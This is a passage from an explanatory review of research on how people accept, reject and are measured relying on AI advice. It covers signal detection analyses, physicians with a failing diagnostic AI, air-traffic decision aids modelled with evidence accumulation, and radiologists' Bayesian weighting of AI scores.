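With the best criterion and a d' of 0.43, the person would beat the AI by only about one percentage point. They would also accept 73 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, compared with 20 per cent in the data. Training staff to use this criterion would improve accuracy, but they would lose most of their ability to stop the AI's errors. If those errors are much more harmful than other mistakes, the reluctance to accept advice seen in the data may be preferable.

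The criterion also gives a rough idea of what people believed about the AI. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a c of 0.63 is ideal for someone who expects the AI to be right in 43 per cent of disagreements. The AI was right in about 62 per cent. But people who knew the true figure might behave the same way if they especially disliked abandoning a correct answer.

The best remedy depends on the task. In the hotel-review dataset, people were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent, so they mainly needed to accept more advice. In the book-review dataset, people were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Their criterion was already close to neutral, and only a large increase in sensitivity would have helped much.

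### A second person instead of advice

Because people are poor at judging advice, Berger and colleagues recommend not showing it to them. In their procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

They tested the procedure by combining answers that people in the datasets had given without advice. It was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27). The least accurate third of people gained 8 points and the most accurate third gained 1.9. However, the procedure did worse than people with AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third.

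The procedure needs a second person in 20 to 49 per cent of cases and produces about one extra correct answer for every eight second opinions. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the procedure uses more human labour than giving advice to one person. A stricter test would also give advised people a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Tie-breakers in a real organisation would probably know that they were settling a dispute, which could change their answers.

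The procedure can be more accurate than advised people and still be much less accurate than the AI alone. Its largest gain over advised people came in the hotel-review dataset. If the people and the AI made errors independently there, their accuracy rates imply that the procedure would be right only about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the AI alone.

The data contradict that assumption of independence. If it held in the example with a person who is right 70 per cent of the time, an equally accurate tie-breaker would be right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the AI was right, and the procedure would reach 81 per cent. In the data, tie-breakers were right in 71 per cent of disagreements when the AI was right, but in only 47 per cent when it was wrong. Cases that mislead the AI evidently tend to mislead people too. With these rates, accuracy in the example falls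 to 78 per cent. The 4.45-point gain is unaffected, because Berger and colleagues calculated it directly from people's answers.

Shared errors are a more serious problem when the first person and the AI agree, because nobody looks at the case again. Only the AI was right in 21 per cent of cases, and only the person in 13 per cent. Since the AI was right 77 per cent of the time overall, both must have been wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, compared with the 7 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Neither answer was based on the other, so agreement can't mean that the person adopted the AI's advice. It is therefore better evidence that the answer is right than agreement by someone who has seen the advice, but it can still be a shared mistake.

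### Physicians and a failing AI

People in the ten datasets mostly erred by rejecting good advice, but people may accept too much bad advice if they expect an AI to be reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally zero.

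The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and 42 per cent of the physicians' final answers agreed with it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half the physicians classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy did not decline detectably, but their final accuracy did, so they must have abandoned correct answers. In the last block, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. This difference, about 1.7 standard errors, is weak evidence that answering first did harm, and there is no sign that it helped.

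The physicians who answered first became less confident in their own initial classifications as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. A physician who did so could override the AI many times and still not realise that it had failed.

### Recommendations and the evidence people require

A recommendation can also change how people judge the case itself. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. The signal was the theme's presence, so d' measured how well people could tell sets with the theme from sets without it.

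One group worked unaided. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The recommendations came alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

Compared with the unaided group, recommendations lowered the criterion for reporting a theme by 0.19 on their own, 0.34 with explanations and 0.21 with the tools. The group without recommendations did not differ significantly from the unaided one. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so measuring performance alone would not have revealed the change. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and warn that it could lead to more false accusations in high-stakes work.

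However, a lower criterion may be an improvement. The baseline criterion (c) was 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to report a theme. If half the sets contained the theme and both kinds of error were equally bad, the best criterion would be zero, and recommendations moved people towards it.

The shift also doesn't prove that people required less evidence. Suppose someone with a d' of 1 and a c of 1.16 copies the AI's answer on one trial in ten and judges the rest as before. If the AI is right on 70 per cent of sets of each kind, the person's measured c falls by about 0.17 and their d' by less than 0.1. Occasional copying could therefore produce nearly all of the effect of showing recommendations alone. Analysing trials by what the AI recommended would help to separate the two explanations.

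Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d' but not c. This shows that people with more knowledge had similar criteria overall to people with less. To show that recommendations affected both groups equally, they would need to compare the size of the shift in c at different levels of knowledge. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the result may not apply to professionals.

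### More information about the advice

Showing people how an AI reached its advice might help them spot bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Half of them also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers selected the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time, both when the two conclusions matched and when they conflicted.

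Matching conclusions therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right, but participants found them persuasive. Showing matching conclusions raised acceptance of right advice from 71 to 80 per cent and of wrong advice from 62.5 to 75 per cent. The criterion for accepting advice (c) fell from −0.43 to −0.76, while sensitivity to whether the advice was right (d') stayed low, at 0.23 without the conclusions and 0.17 with them. Showing conflicting conclusions made almost no difference.

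These criteria are not comparable with the 0.63 from the ten datasets, because participants saw the advice before giving their only answer.

Information about how likely the advice is to be right may be more useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses signal detection theory to show that a less accurate AI can help people more if its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, suppose an AI judges 100 cases. It gets 55 right of the 60 it is confident about and 20 right of the other 40, so it is 75 per cent accurate overall. A person who is 70 per cent accurate on both groups could get 83 cases right by accepting the confident answers and deciding the rest alone. With an AI that is 80 per cent accurate but equally confident about every case, the person would get 80 right by always following it.

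### When the AI or the person has no answer

An AI that recognises its weak cases could also decline to advise on them, which researchers call abstention. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do receive. They asked 455 people eight questions about personal finance, each with two good options and several clearly worse ones. The AI advised one group on every question but abstained on two of the first six for the other group. On the last two questions, it always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

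Among the 115 people who rated their own financial expertise highest, abstention raised acceptance on those last two questions from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent. Among the others, acceptance was 73.4 per cent without abstention and 68.1 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts may have been tiring of constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. Acceptance did not fall among those whose AI sometimes abstained.

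Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to self-rated experts finding it less mentally taxing to weigh each recommendation when the AI sometimes abstained. But in their analysis, this effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase. The comparison group also received two recommendations to choose a different option at the stage when the other group received none, but the researchers found no evidence that these extra disagreements explained the result.

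The experiment cannot show whether abstention helps people recognise bad advice. The AI abstained at random and every recommendation was sound, so there was no false alarm rate from which to calculate d'. Participants had also read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. If that were true of a real system, it would be a good reason to accept advice more readily.

Analysts also have to decide how to count abstentions. In one of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used, an AI checked news headlines and was unsure about 65 per cent of the true ones. Following the original researchers, they counted "unsure" as wrong, which made the AI 52 per cent accurate. Without those headlines, it would have been at least 78 per cent accurate. Counting "unsure" as wrong also makes people who kept believing a true headline appear to have resisted bad advice, when the AI had not given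 any.

Undecided participants create a similar problem. In the fake-video dataset and one of the skin cancer datasets, participants answered on a sliding scale. Berger and colleagues randomly assigned answers at the exact midpoint to one side or the other, so undecided people were recorded as having an opinion they didn't have.

Suppose 100 people watch a video that the AI calls fake. Before seeing its answer, 40 say "fake", 40 say "genuine" and 20 are undecided. After seeing it, 10 of the 40 who said "genuine" switch to "fake", and all 20 undecided people also choose "fake". Randomly assigning the undecided people an initial answer would put about 10 of them in the "genuine" group, so the data would show 20 switches among 50 people, or 40 per cent. But only 25 per cent of the people who actually disagreed with the AI changed their minds, while all the undecided people adopted its answer.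 The other 10 undecided people would appear to have agreed with the AI from the start, so the data wouldn't show that they had adopted its answer.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) treats indecision differently. Participants judged whether their teammates were humans or AIs, and the researchers reported "Not sure" answers separately rather than counting them as either judgement. This avoids assigning opinions to undecided people, but if people are unsure mainly about the hardest cases, a d' based on the remaining answers will overstate how well they can tell the two apart. In a study of advice, researchers could report how often undecided people adopt the AI's answer, alongside the switching rate for people who had disagreed with it.

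## Image labelling and air-traffic control: inferring reliance nobody stated

When advice is on the screen from the start, people give no first answer without it, so researchers can't calculate a switching rate and have to estimate what each person would have said unaided. Only four of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed showed advice this way.

### One agreement rate, many levels of reliance

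Suppose an analyst agrees with 85 of the AI's 100 labels. The analyst would have given some of those labels anyway. Let q be the probability that the analyst's own answer matches the AI's, through skill or by chance, and let a be the probability that the analyst adopts the AI's answer. Then:

agreement = a + (1 − a)q

The result is 0.85 both when q is 0.70 and a is 0.5 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70) and when q is 0.85 and a is 0. An observer who doesn't know q can say only that a lies between 0 and 0.85. Statisticians call a quantity unidentified when different values of it fit the data equally well.

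The two analysts' records look the same until the AI changes. Suppose a faulty update makes the AI's labels so bad that each analyst's own answers would match only 5 per cent of them. The analyst with a = 0.5 will still agree with about 53 per cent of the labels, while the one with a = 0 will agree with 5 per cent.

Rearranging the formula gives a = (agreement − q) / (1 − q). An employer can measure q by hiding the AI's labels on some pictures and counting how often the person's labels match the hidden ones. But one person rarely provides enough data for a precise estimate of a. With 192 aided and 64 unaided pictures, an agreement rate of 85 per cent and a q of 0.70, the 95 per cent interval for a runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. The two sets of pictures also have to be equally difficult. If a supervisor hides the labels only on easy pictures, the measured q will be too high and the estimate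 of a too low.

Even a precise value of a can describe two different ways of working. One analyst copies half the labels without looking at the picture and judges the rest independently. Another studies every picture and, when the label differs from their own answer, switches to the label half the time. With a q of 0.70, the first analyst copies 50 labels in 100 and the second switches to only 15, but both end up agreeing with 85. Their choices alone therefore can't show which of them is checking every label.

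### Estimating the missing answer

Tejeda and colleagues developed their model for an experiment in which people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. Each of the 60 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, classified 256 pictures, 192 with an AI's advice on the screen and 64 without. Nobody saw the same picture twice, so the researchers could not compare a person's aided and unaided answers to the same picture.

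For every picture, the researchers knew the correct label, the person's final answer and whether the person's confidence was low, medium or high. On aided pictures, they also knew the AI's label and confidence. They had to infer what the person would have answered unaided, how confident they would have been, and how willing they were to switch.

The first part of the model estimates the chance θ that a person would classify a picture correctly without help. It uses item-response theory, which test designers use to separate the ability of pupils from the difficulty of questions:

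ln[θ / (1 − θ)] = discrimination × ability − difficulty

Discrimination is how strongly a picture separates able people from less able ones. If discrimination is 1, someone with an ability of 1 has a 62 per cent chance of correctly labelling a picture of difficulty 0.5 and a 27 per cent chance of correctly labelling one of difficulty 2. A person's 64 unaided answers indicate their ability. Other people's unaided answers, a median of 15 per picture, indicate the difficulty of the pictures the person saw with advice.

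In the model, people who mislabel a picture are equally likely to choose any of the other 15 labels. People's confidence is a noisy reflection of θ. They keep their own answer if it matches the AI's, and otherwise switch to the AI's with probability a.

For example, suppose θ is 0.60 and a is 0.30. When the AI is right, the person agrees with it 72 per cent of the time (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30), mostly because they would have been right anyway. When the AI is wrong, the person agrees with it about 32 per cent of the time, although they would have chosen that particular wrong label less than 3 per cent of the time unaided. Nearly all of this agreement is adoption, so the AI's mistakes are especially informative about reliance.

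This inference works only if people's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels. A distorted photograph of a dog may look like a bear to both the person and the AI. If 30 per cent of people would call it a bear without advice and nobody adopts the AI's advice, the model will still estimate a reliance of about 28 per cent for that picture. The ten datasets in the previous section suggest that people and AIs make some of the same mistakes, although those tasks had only two answers.

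Reliance also varies with the circumstances, so the researchers estimated a separate value of a for each combination of three levels of the person's confidence and four levels of the AI's. That gives 12 values per person from 192 aided pictures, an average of 16 pictures each. To compensate for having so few pictures per value, the model is hierarchical. It estimates the group's typical values at the same time and pulls each person's estimates towards them.

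### What the picture experiments found

Each participant worked with a version of the AI that was less accurate than people on average, about as accurate, or more accurate. Nobody told them which version they had, but they learned the correct answer after every picture. The estimates show that participants were most likely to adopt advice when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and that they adopted more advice from the more accurate versions.

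Even the least accurate AI improved people's accuracy. People could ignore most of its advice and still benefit from it on pictures where the AI was confident and they were not. Such pictures were fairly rare when the distortion was mild, because people and the AI tended to find the same pictures easy. With heavy distortion, about a third of the time one was confident and the other was unsure.

The steady ordering of the three levels was partly built into the model. Because few answers had medium confidence, the researchers required group-level reliance to change in only one direction as people's confidence rose. This requirement did not set the size of the differences. The researchers also estimated the missing answers, then treated the most probable ones as if they had observed them. This ignores the uncertainty in those answers, so the reliance estimates probably look more precise than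 they are.

The main check was a second experiment, in which another 75 people answered before seeing the advice. Their observed switching rates followed the same pattern as the estimates, though some differed in size. Final accuracy with the three AIs was 57, 62 and 68 per cent when the advice appeared at once, and 56, 61 and 65 per cent when people answered first.

Tejeda and colleagues conclude that the format makes no important difference to how people use advice. But with only 20 or 25 people per AI in each experiment, a difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The check also depends on the assumption, disputed in other research, that answering first does not change reliance. If it does, the estimates from the first experiment should not match the switching in the second, and their similarity could result from two errors that offset each other. A stronger test would have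 the same people work in both formats and measure how well the model predicts who switches most.

The model also reproduced the main trends in answers not used to fit it, but it somewhat underestimated how much the advice helped. This may be because the display shaded all 16 categories according to the probability the AI gave them. A person could take a hint from the AI's second choice, and the model would count the result as the person's own answer.

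People may also look less carefully when advice is available. Suppose this lower effort reduces an analyst's q from 0.70 on unaided pictures to 0.60 on aided ones. An agreement rate of 85 per cent then implies an a of 0.63, not 0.50. Unaided trials can't measure this loss of effort, since it happens only when the advice is on the screen.

Tejeda and colleagues also assessed how well people relied on the AI. Given participants' unaided accuracy and confidence, the best policy for each combination of the person's and the AI's confidence was either always to accept the AI's advice or never to accept it. Participants' actual policies were more accurate than 97, 87 and 92 per cent of randomly generated ones for the three AIs. This is a weak test because many random policies are absurd, such as those that accept advice mainly when the person is sure and the AI is not. The result is still consistent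 with the companion study by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, which found no automation bias (a tendency to favour a machine's advice over better evidence). Participants had two advantages that many professionals lack. They were good at recognising everyday objects, and they found out immediately whether the AI had been right.

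### Predicting acceptance

Other models aim mainly to forecast which recommendations people will accept, which does not require separating a from q.

In 2022, Wang, Lu and Yin modelled acceptance with cumulative prospect theory, an economic theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, feel losses more strongly, and give small probabilities too much weight. *Decoding AI's Nudge* describes their model as an analysis of the benefits and costs of accepting or rejecting a recommendation. An analyst with such preferences might reject advice that is probably right because being wrong after changing their answer would feel worse than being wrong after keeping it. But the analyst could also reject the advice because they doubt the AI, and the choice alone does not show which reason applies. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* criticises such models for treating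 reliance as an analytical process, and uses a Markov model instead.

*Decoding AI's Nudge* instead models advice as changing how much importance people give to the facts of a case. The researchers tested the model on people predicting whether patients had diabetes. The model first describes unaided decisions with a logistic equation, which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Advice then shifts every weight up or down by an amount proportional to the AI's confidence.

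Suppose a patient scores 0.8 for blood sugar, with a weight of 2, and 0.9 for physical activity, with a weight of −2 because exercise counts against diabetes. The total is 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, which gives a 45 per cent probability of diabetes, so the person judging the case would answer "no diabetes". The AI answers "diabetes" with a confidence of 0.9. If advice at full confidence would add 0.4 to each weight, this advice adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The total rises to about 0.41 and the probability to 60 per cent, so the model predicts that the person will answer "diabetes". For someone who distrusts the AI, the adjustment has the opposite sign and moves them away from its answer.

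The framework uses the same basic equation for advice shown at once, advice shown after a first answer, and an explanation without a recommendation. It predicted people's decisions more accurately than the rival models it was compared with, even with limited data. The fitted adjustments suggested that explanations redirected intuitive thinkers' attention more than reflective thinkers'.

However, the adjustments are hard to interpret. If a person copies the AI without reconsidering the patient, the model can only represent their answer as a change in the weights. The equation also makes advice less influential when a patient's scores are low. In the example, if the patient scored 0.1 for both facts, the total would move by only 0.07 instead of 0.61. This difference depends on how the researchers scaled the measurements, and there is no evidence that people trust an AI less when a patient's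 scores are low.

*Mix and Match* addresses another weakness, the assumption that everyone relies on AI in the same way. It represents decision-makers as a mixture of types, each with its own decision process, and infers the types from limited data. An average a of 0.5 could describe a team in which everyone adopts the advice half the time, or one in which half the members always adopt it and the rest never do. With a q of 0.70, each member of the first team would agree with about 85 per cent of labels. In the second team, half would agree with all of them and half with about 70 per cent. A manager would respond differently to these teams, but identifying the two groups in the second requires enough decisions from each person.

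### A race between two answers

Evidence accumulation models use both a person's answer and the time they took to decide. In one family of these models, each possible answer has its own running total of evidence, and the person gives the answer whose total reaches its threshold first.

*Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) explains what the parts of such a model represent. The rate at which evidence accumulates measures how efficiently a person processes the information, which depends on how clear it is and how much attention they give it. The height of the threshold measures caution. Another parameter covers the time needed to take in the display and press a key.

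The air-traffic experiments use a version called the linear ballistic accumulator. Each total starts at a random point and rises in a straight line, at a rate that varies from one decision to the next. This randomness is why someone can make a mistake on a problem they usually solve.

Suppose two aircraft will pass dangerously close to each other. A controller's evidence for "conflict" grows by 40 units a second and the evidence for "no conflict" by 25, and the controller gives whichever answer reaches 100 units first. On average, "conflict" reaches 100 first, after 2.5 seconds. The table shows how three possible effects of advice would change this race between the two answers.

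| Effect of the advice | Right advice: "conflict" finishes | Right advice: "no conflict" finishes | Wrong advice: "conflict" finishes | Wrong advice: "no conflict" finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.5 s | 4.0 s | 2.5 s | 4.0 s |
| Adds 10 units a second to the advised answer | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | 2.5 s | 2.9 s |
| Takes 10 units a second from the other answer | 2.5 s | 6.7 s | 3.3 s | 4.0 s |
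| Lowers the threshold for the advised answer to 80 | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |

All three effects widen the gap between the finishing times when the advice is right and narrow it when the advice is wrong. A wider gap makes random variation in the rates less likely to cause an error, so all three raise the controller's accuracy with right advice and lower it with wrong advice. Response times are therefore needed to show which effect is at work. Only suppressing the answer that was not recommended slows correct responses when the advice is wrong without speeding them up when it is right.

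Extra evidence and a lower threshold look more alike, but they affect easy and hard decisions differently. In a hard decision, where the correct answer's rate is 20, extra evidence cuts the response time from 5.0 seconds to 3.3, and the lower threshold cuts it to 4.0. In an easy decision, where the rate is 80, the lower threshold saves more time. Researchers need the whole spread of response times, not just the average, to separate these two effects.

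### Advice about aircraft conflicts

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues applied this model to 24 people who each made 2,400 decisions over two days. The participants, students and members of the public, watched pairs of simulated aircraft flying at the same altitude and had eight seconds to decide whether the two would come within five nautical miles of each other. For half the decisions, an aid displayed its recommendation under each aircraft's details. The aid was wrong once in every ten decisions, which made it about as accurate as the participants.

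The researchers compared aided decisions with unaided ones about closely matched pairs of aircraft.

| | Accuracy | Average time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 2.08 s |
| Matched decisions without the aid | 89% | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 2.48 s |
| Matched decisions without the aid | 89% | 2.02 s |

Participants agreed with the aid on about 87 per cent of decisions, but their unaided answers would have matched it on about 81 per cent. Comparing these rates gives a simple estimate of adoption. An observer who saw only the 87 per cent might conclude that participants were following the aid almost blindly.

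A single value of a does not describe them well either. Agreement rose from 89 to 94 per cent when the aid was right, so a was about 0.45, and from 11 to 27 per cent when it was wrong, so a was about 0.18. The first figure is imprecise because it depends on a small difference between two high percentages, but we would expect a difference in this direction under a race model, where advice has most influence when the race is close. Participants about to contradict right advice usually have weak evidence for their answer, while those about to contradict wrong advice often have strong evidence.

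The response times match the pattern for suppression. Right advice did not make correct answers faster, and wrong advice made them almost half a second slower. These times also make widespread blind copying unlikely. If participants had copied right advice without looking a third of the time, taking one second each time, the average time would have fallen to about 1.7 seconds unless the remaining decisions had become slower.

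The fitted model supported the same conclusion. Advice reduced the rate for the opposing response by 10 to 13 times the statistical uncertainty of the estimate. It raised the rate for the advised response much less, by 2 to 3 times the uncertainty. In simulations with the fitted model, suppressing the opposing response produced most of the benefit of right advice and most of the harm from wrong advice. Participants with more suppression gained more accuracy from the aid, while those with a larger boost to the advised response lost more when the aid was wrong.

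Thresholds were slightly lower with the aid on the second day, but the difference was too small to affect performance much. A reviewer suggested that participants might read the advice first and start closer to the advised answer. In the model, this is equivalent to a lower threshold for that answer. The researchers fitted a version that allowed this and found no support for it.

Strickland and colleagues see suppression as a safeguard, because advice that only holds back the opposing answer can't trigger a response without evidence from the aircraft for the advised answer. But that evidence can be weak. In the example in the table, stronger suppression could slow "conflict" so much that "no conflict" is reached first at its ordinary pace. The controller would have looked at the aircraft and still given the wrong answer because of the aid.

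The payment scheme may also have encouraged suppression. In aided blocks, the penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for rejecting right advice. Someone who copied all 600 recommendations in a block would have got 540 right and 60 wrong, scoring 540 − 9 × 60 = 0 and earning no bonus. The researchers did not tell participants the exact penalties, but warned them that the penalty for accepting wrong advice was much larger. They acknowledge that people might use an aid differently if such mistakes were penalised less.

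### Better aids and a second task

*Automated decision aids* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, varied the aid's reliability. Participants mostly treated an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time as an adviser, and its recommendations contributed little evidence directly. When the aid was right 95 per cent of the time, its advice directly added evidence for the recommended answer. Participants for whom this direct contribution was larger also reported more trust in the aid. In the 2021 experiment, trust was not significantly related to how much the aid helped or harmed people.

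Letting advice count directly is more dangerous than suppression, because the advice alone could in principle reach the threshold. This isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since a person who is right 89 per cent of the time has good reason to give a lot of weight to an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time. The model describes how advice enters the decision, but not whether the person relies on it too much, which depends on the aid's accuracy and the consequences of errors.

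More recent results make the division between the two effects less certain. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, refitted data from an experiment in which participants detected conflicts and sometimes also had to remember to press a different key for aircraft with certain call signs. Removing both effects of advice from the model made the fit much worse, so advice clearly changed the rates in some way.

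The researchers tested each effect with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support an effect with how well they support its absence. With the second task, the Bayes factor for suppression was 547, very strong support. Without the second task, in conditions more like those of the 2021 experiment, it was 1.001, so the data favoured neither possibility. Another measure did support suppression in these conditions, with less than a 1 per cent probability that the effect was zero or in the opposite direction. For evidence added directly by the advice, the Bayes factors were 0.24 with the second task and 0.43 without it, which both mildly favour no effect.

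The direct effect was still larger without the second task than with it (Bayes factor of about 15 for the difference). Strickland and colleagues consider the smaller effect under the second task a sensible adaptation. If advice could quickly push "conflict" or "no conflict" over its threshold, participants would have less time to notice a special call sign. An aid that speeds up the main decision could therefore make people miss other things they are supposed to check.

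### What response times leave open

The units of evidence in these models are arbitrary. Doubling every rate and threshold in the table would not change any finishing times, so researchers fix one quantity and measure the others relative to it. They can say that advice changed one rate more than another, but not how much evidence a recommendation provides in absolute terms.

The distinction between adding evidence and suppressing the alternative also exists only in models with separate totals. The diffusion decision model, which is at least as well established, keeps a single total that moves towards one answer or the other. Evidence for "conflict" is automatically evidence against "no conflict", so advice cannot change one without changing the other. Response times do not always show which kind of model is right, either. *Implications of Visual Attention Phenomena for Models of Preferential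 Choice* points out that some models with inhibition make exactly the same predictions for choices between two options as models in which one answer has to lead by a certain margin. It suggests looking at the effects of attention, on which the models differ.

A more ordinary explanation for the slow responses is that people check twice. A participant may decide that two aircraft are in conflict, notice that the aid disagrees, and look at the aircraft again. This would slow correct answers after wrong advice and leave other answers almost unchanged, just as suppression does. Strickland and colleagues propose using this pattern to recognise suppression in workplaces where there are too few decisions to fit the full model, but the pattern alone can't distinguish suppression from a second look.

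Most evidence accumulation models assume that a decision is one continuous process, and researchers developed them mainly for decisions that take less than about 1.5 seconds. In *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, Boag et al. (2025) accept that longer decisions may involve several stages. They report that the standard models have still fitted decisions averaging 2 to 10 seconds well, and that simulations produced sensible results even when the single-process assumption was false. They also stress that valid conclusions depend on a close match between a model's assumptions and the task. The results are reassuring about general conclusions such as "people became more cautious", but less so here, because a good fit would not reveal whether an apparent suppression was really a second look. An experimenter could test for rechecking by recording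 whether people's eyes return to the aircraft after they read the advice.

Finally, these models estimate tendencies and can't identify individual cases of adoption. The analyst who studies every picture, with a q of 0.70 and an a of 0.5, accepts 85 labels in 100, of which 70 match the analyst's own judgement and 15 do not. A long response time on a picture might be a sign of adoption, but a hard picture that the analyst eventually judged alone could take just as long. If one of the 85 labels later turns out to be wrong, the model can give only the probability that the analyst adopted the AI's mistake.

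## Radiologists and judges: wrong beliefs or a price on disagreement

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of its positive findings, but some rejected half and others accepted nearly all. Those who rejected many findings may have thought the AI was often wrong, or they may have trusted it as much as their colleagues did but worried more about treating a healthy patient.

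Economists separate these explanations by splitting a decision into a belief, here the probability that the patient is ill, and a threshold for acting on it. As with the decision to fire, a record of final choices includes neither the belief nor the threshold.

### Asking for a probability as well as a decision

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. For each condition, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Depending on the trial, they also saw an AI's probability, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that uses only the X-ray.

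To see how the AI changed radiologists' beliefs, the researchers had 68 of them assess the same patients with and without it. Some waited at least two weeks between readings, and others saw the AI's probability only after finishing their unaided readings.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. If the AI detected a condition that the whole panel missed, the researchers would have counted it as an error.

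Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the radiologists' probabilities and decisions that the median radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a missed case. The same rule as for firing implies that this radiologist should recommend follow-up when the probability of illness exceeds one third (odds of 1 to 2).

### Combining two readings of one X-ray

Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine a radiologist's reading with the AI's. It is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because separate pieces of evidence then add up. Agarwal and colleagues use a version that allows for mistakes:

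ln(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × ln(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal Bayesian has b and d equal to 1 and uses only the information that the AI's score adds to their own reading. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, so a suspicious shadow may influence both. If it does, a radiologist who treats the two readings as independent will count that shadow twice.

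In the best-fitting version, b is 0.26, d is 0.88, and the radiologists treat the readings as independent. They therefore make two mistakes, giving the AI too little weight and ignoring the overlap. The researchers also fitted two versions in which radiologists allow for the overlap, where b is 0.25 and 0.53, but statistical tests clearly rejected both. Radiologists give the AI too little weight in all three versions, but the degree of underweighting is less certain. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, also finds that radiologists underweighted the AI.

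The radiologists may have given the AI low weight because they had a mistaken idea of how good it was, even if they reasoned correctly from that idea. Agarwal and colleagues leave this possibility open. However, the radiologists had read about the AI's past performance and seen its output for 50 example patients, and only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

### One patient through the formula

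Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a lung opacity at 30 per cent and the AI puts it at 40 per cent. For simplicity, assume that each figure is accurate on its own, so that 40 per cent of patients with this AI score have the condition. About 15 per cent of all cases in the experiment were positive.

The radiologist's odds are 0.30/0.70, so the log odds are −0.85. The AI's score raises the odds for a typical patient from 0.17 to 0.67. If the two readings were independent, the score would add ln(0.67/0.17), or about 1.35, to the radiologist's log odds.

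| How the radiologist combines the readings | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | −0.85 | 30% |
| Treats the readings as independent and gives both full weight | 1.35 − 0.85 = 0.50 | 62% |
| Treats the readings as independent and uses the fitted weights | 0.26 × 1.35 − 0.88 × 0.85 = −0.40 | 40% |
| Ideal Bayesian, if the AI has only noticed the same shadow | 0 − 0.85 = −0.85 | 30% |

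The second row is so high because both readings are above the usual 15 per cent, and two independent warnings are stronger evidence than one. But if the AI's score reflects only what the radiologist already saw, it adds nothing. The correct probability is then still 30 per cent, which is below the threshold of one third, so the patient doesn't need follow-up. A radiologist with the fitted weights moves to 40 per cent and recommends follow-up. The threshold has not changed, so the unnecessary follow-up comes entirely from a wrong belief.

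In this example, giving the AI too little weight limits the harm from double counting. If a hospital persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them about the overlap, it would move them closer to 62 per cent.

### When the AI's score helped

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. It would score a patient with a condition higher than a patient without it about 85 per cent of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's score and a radiologist's reading would raise this to 88 per cent.

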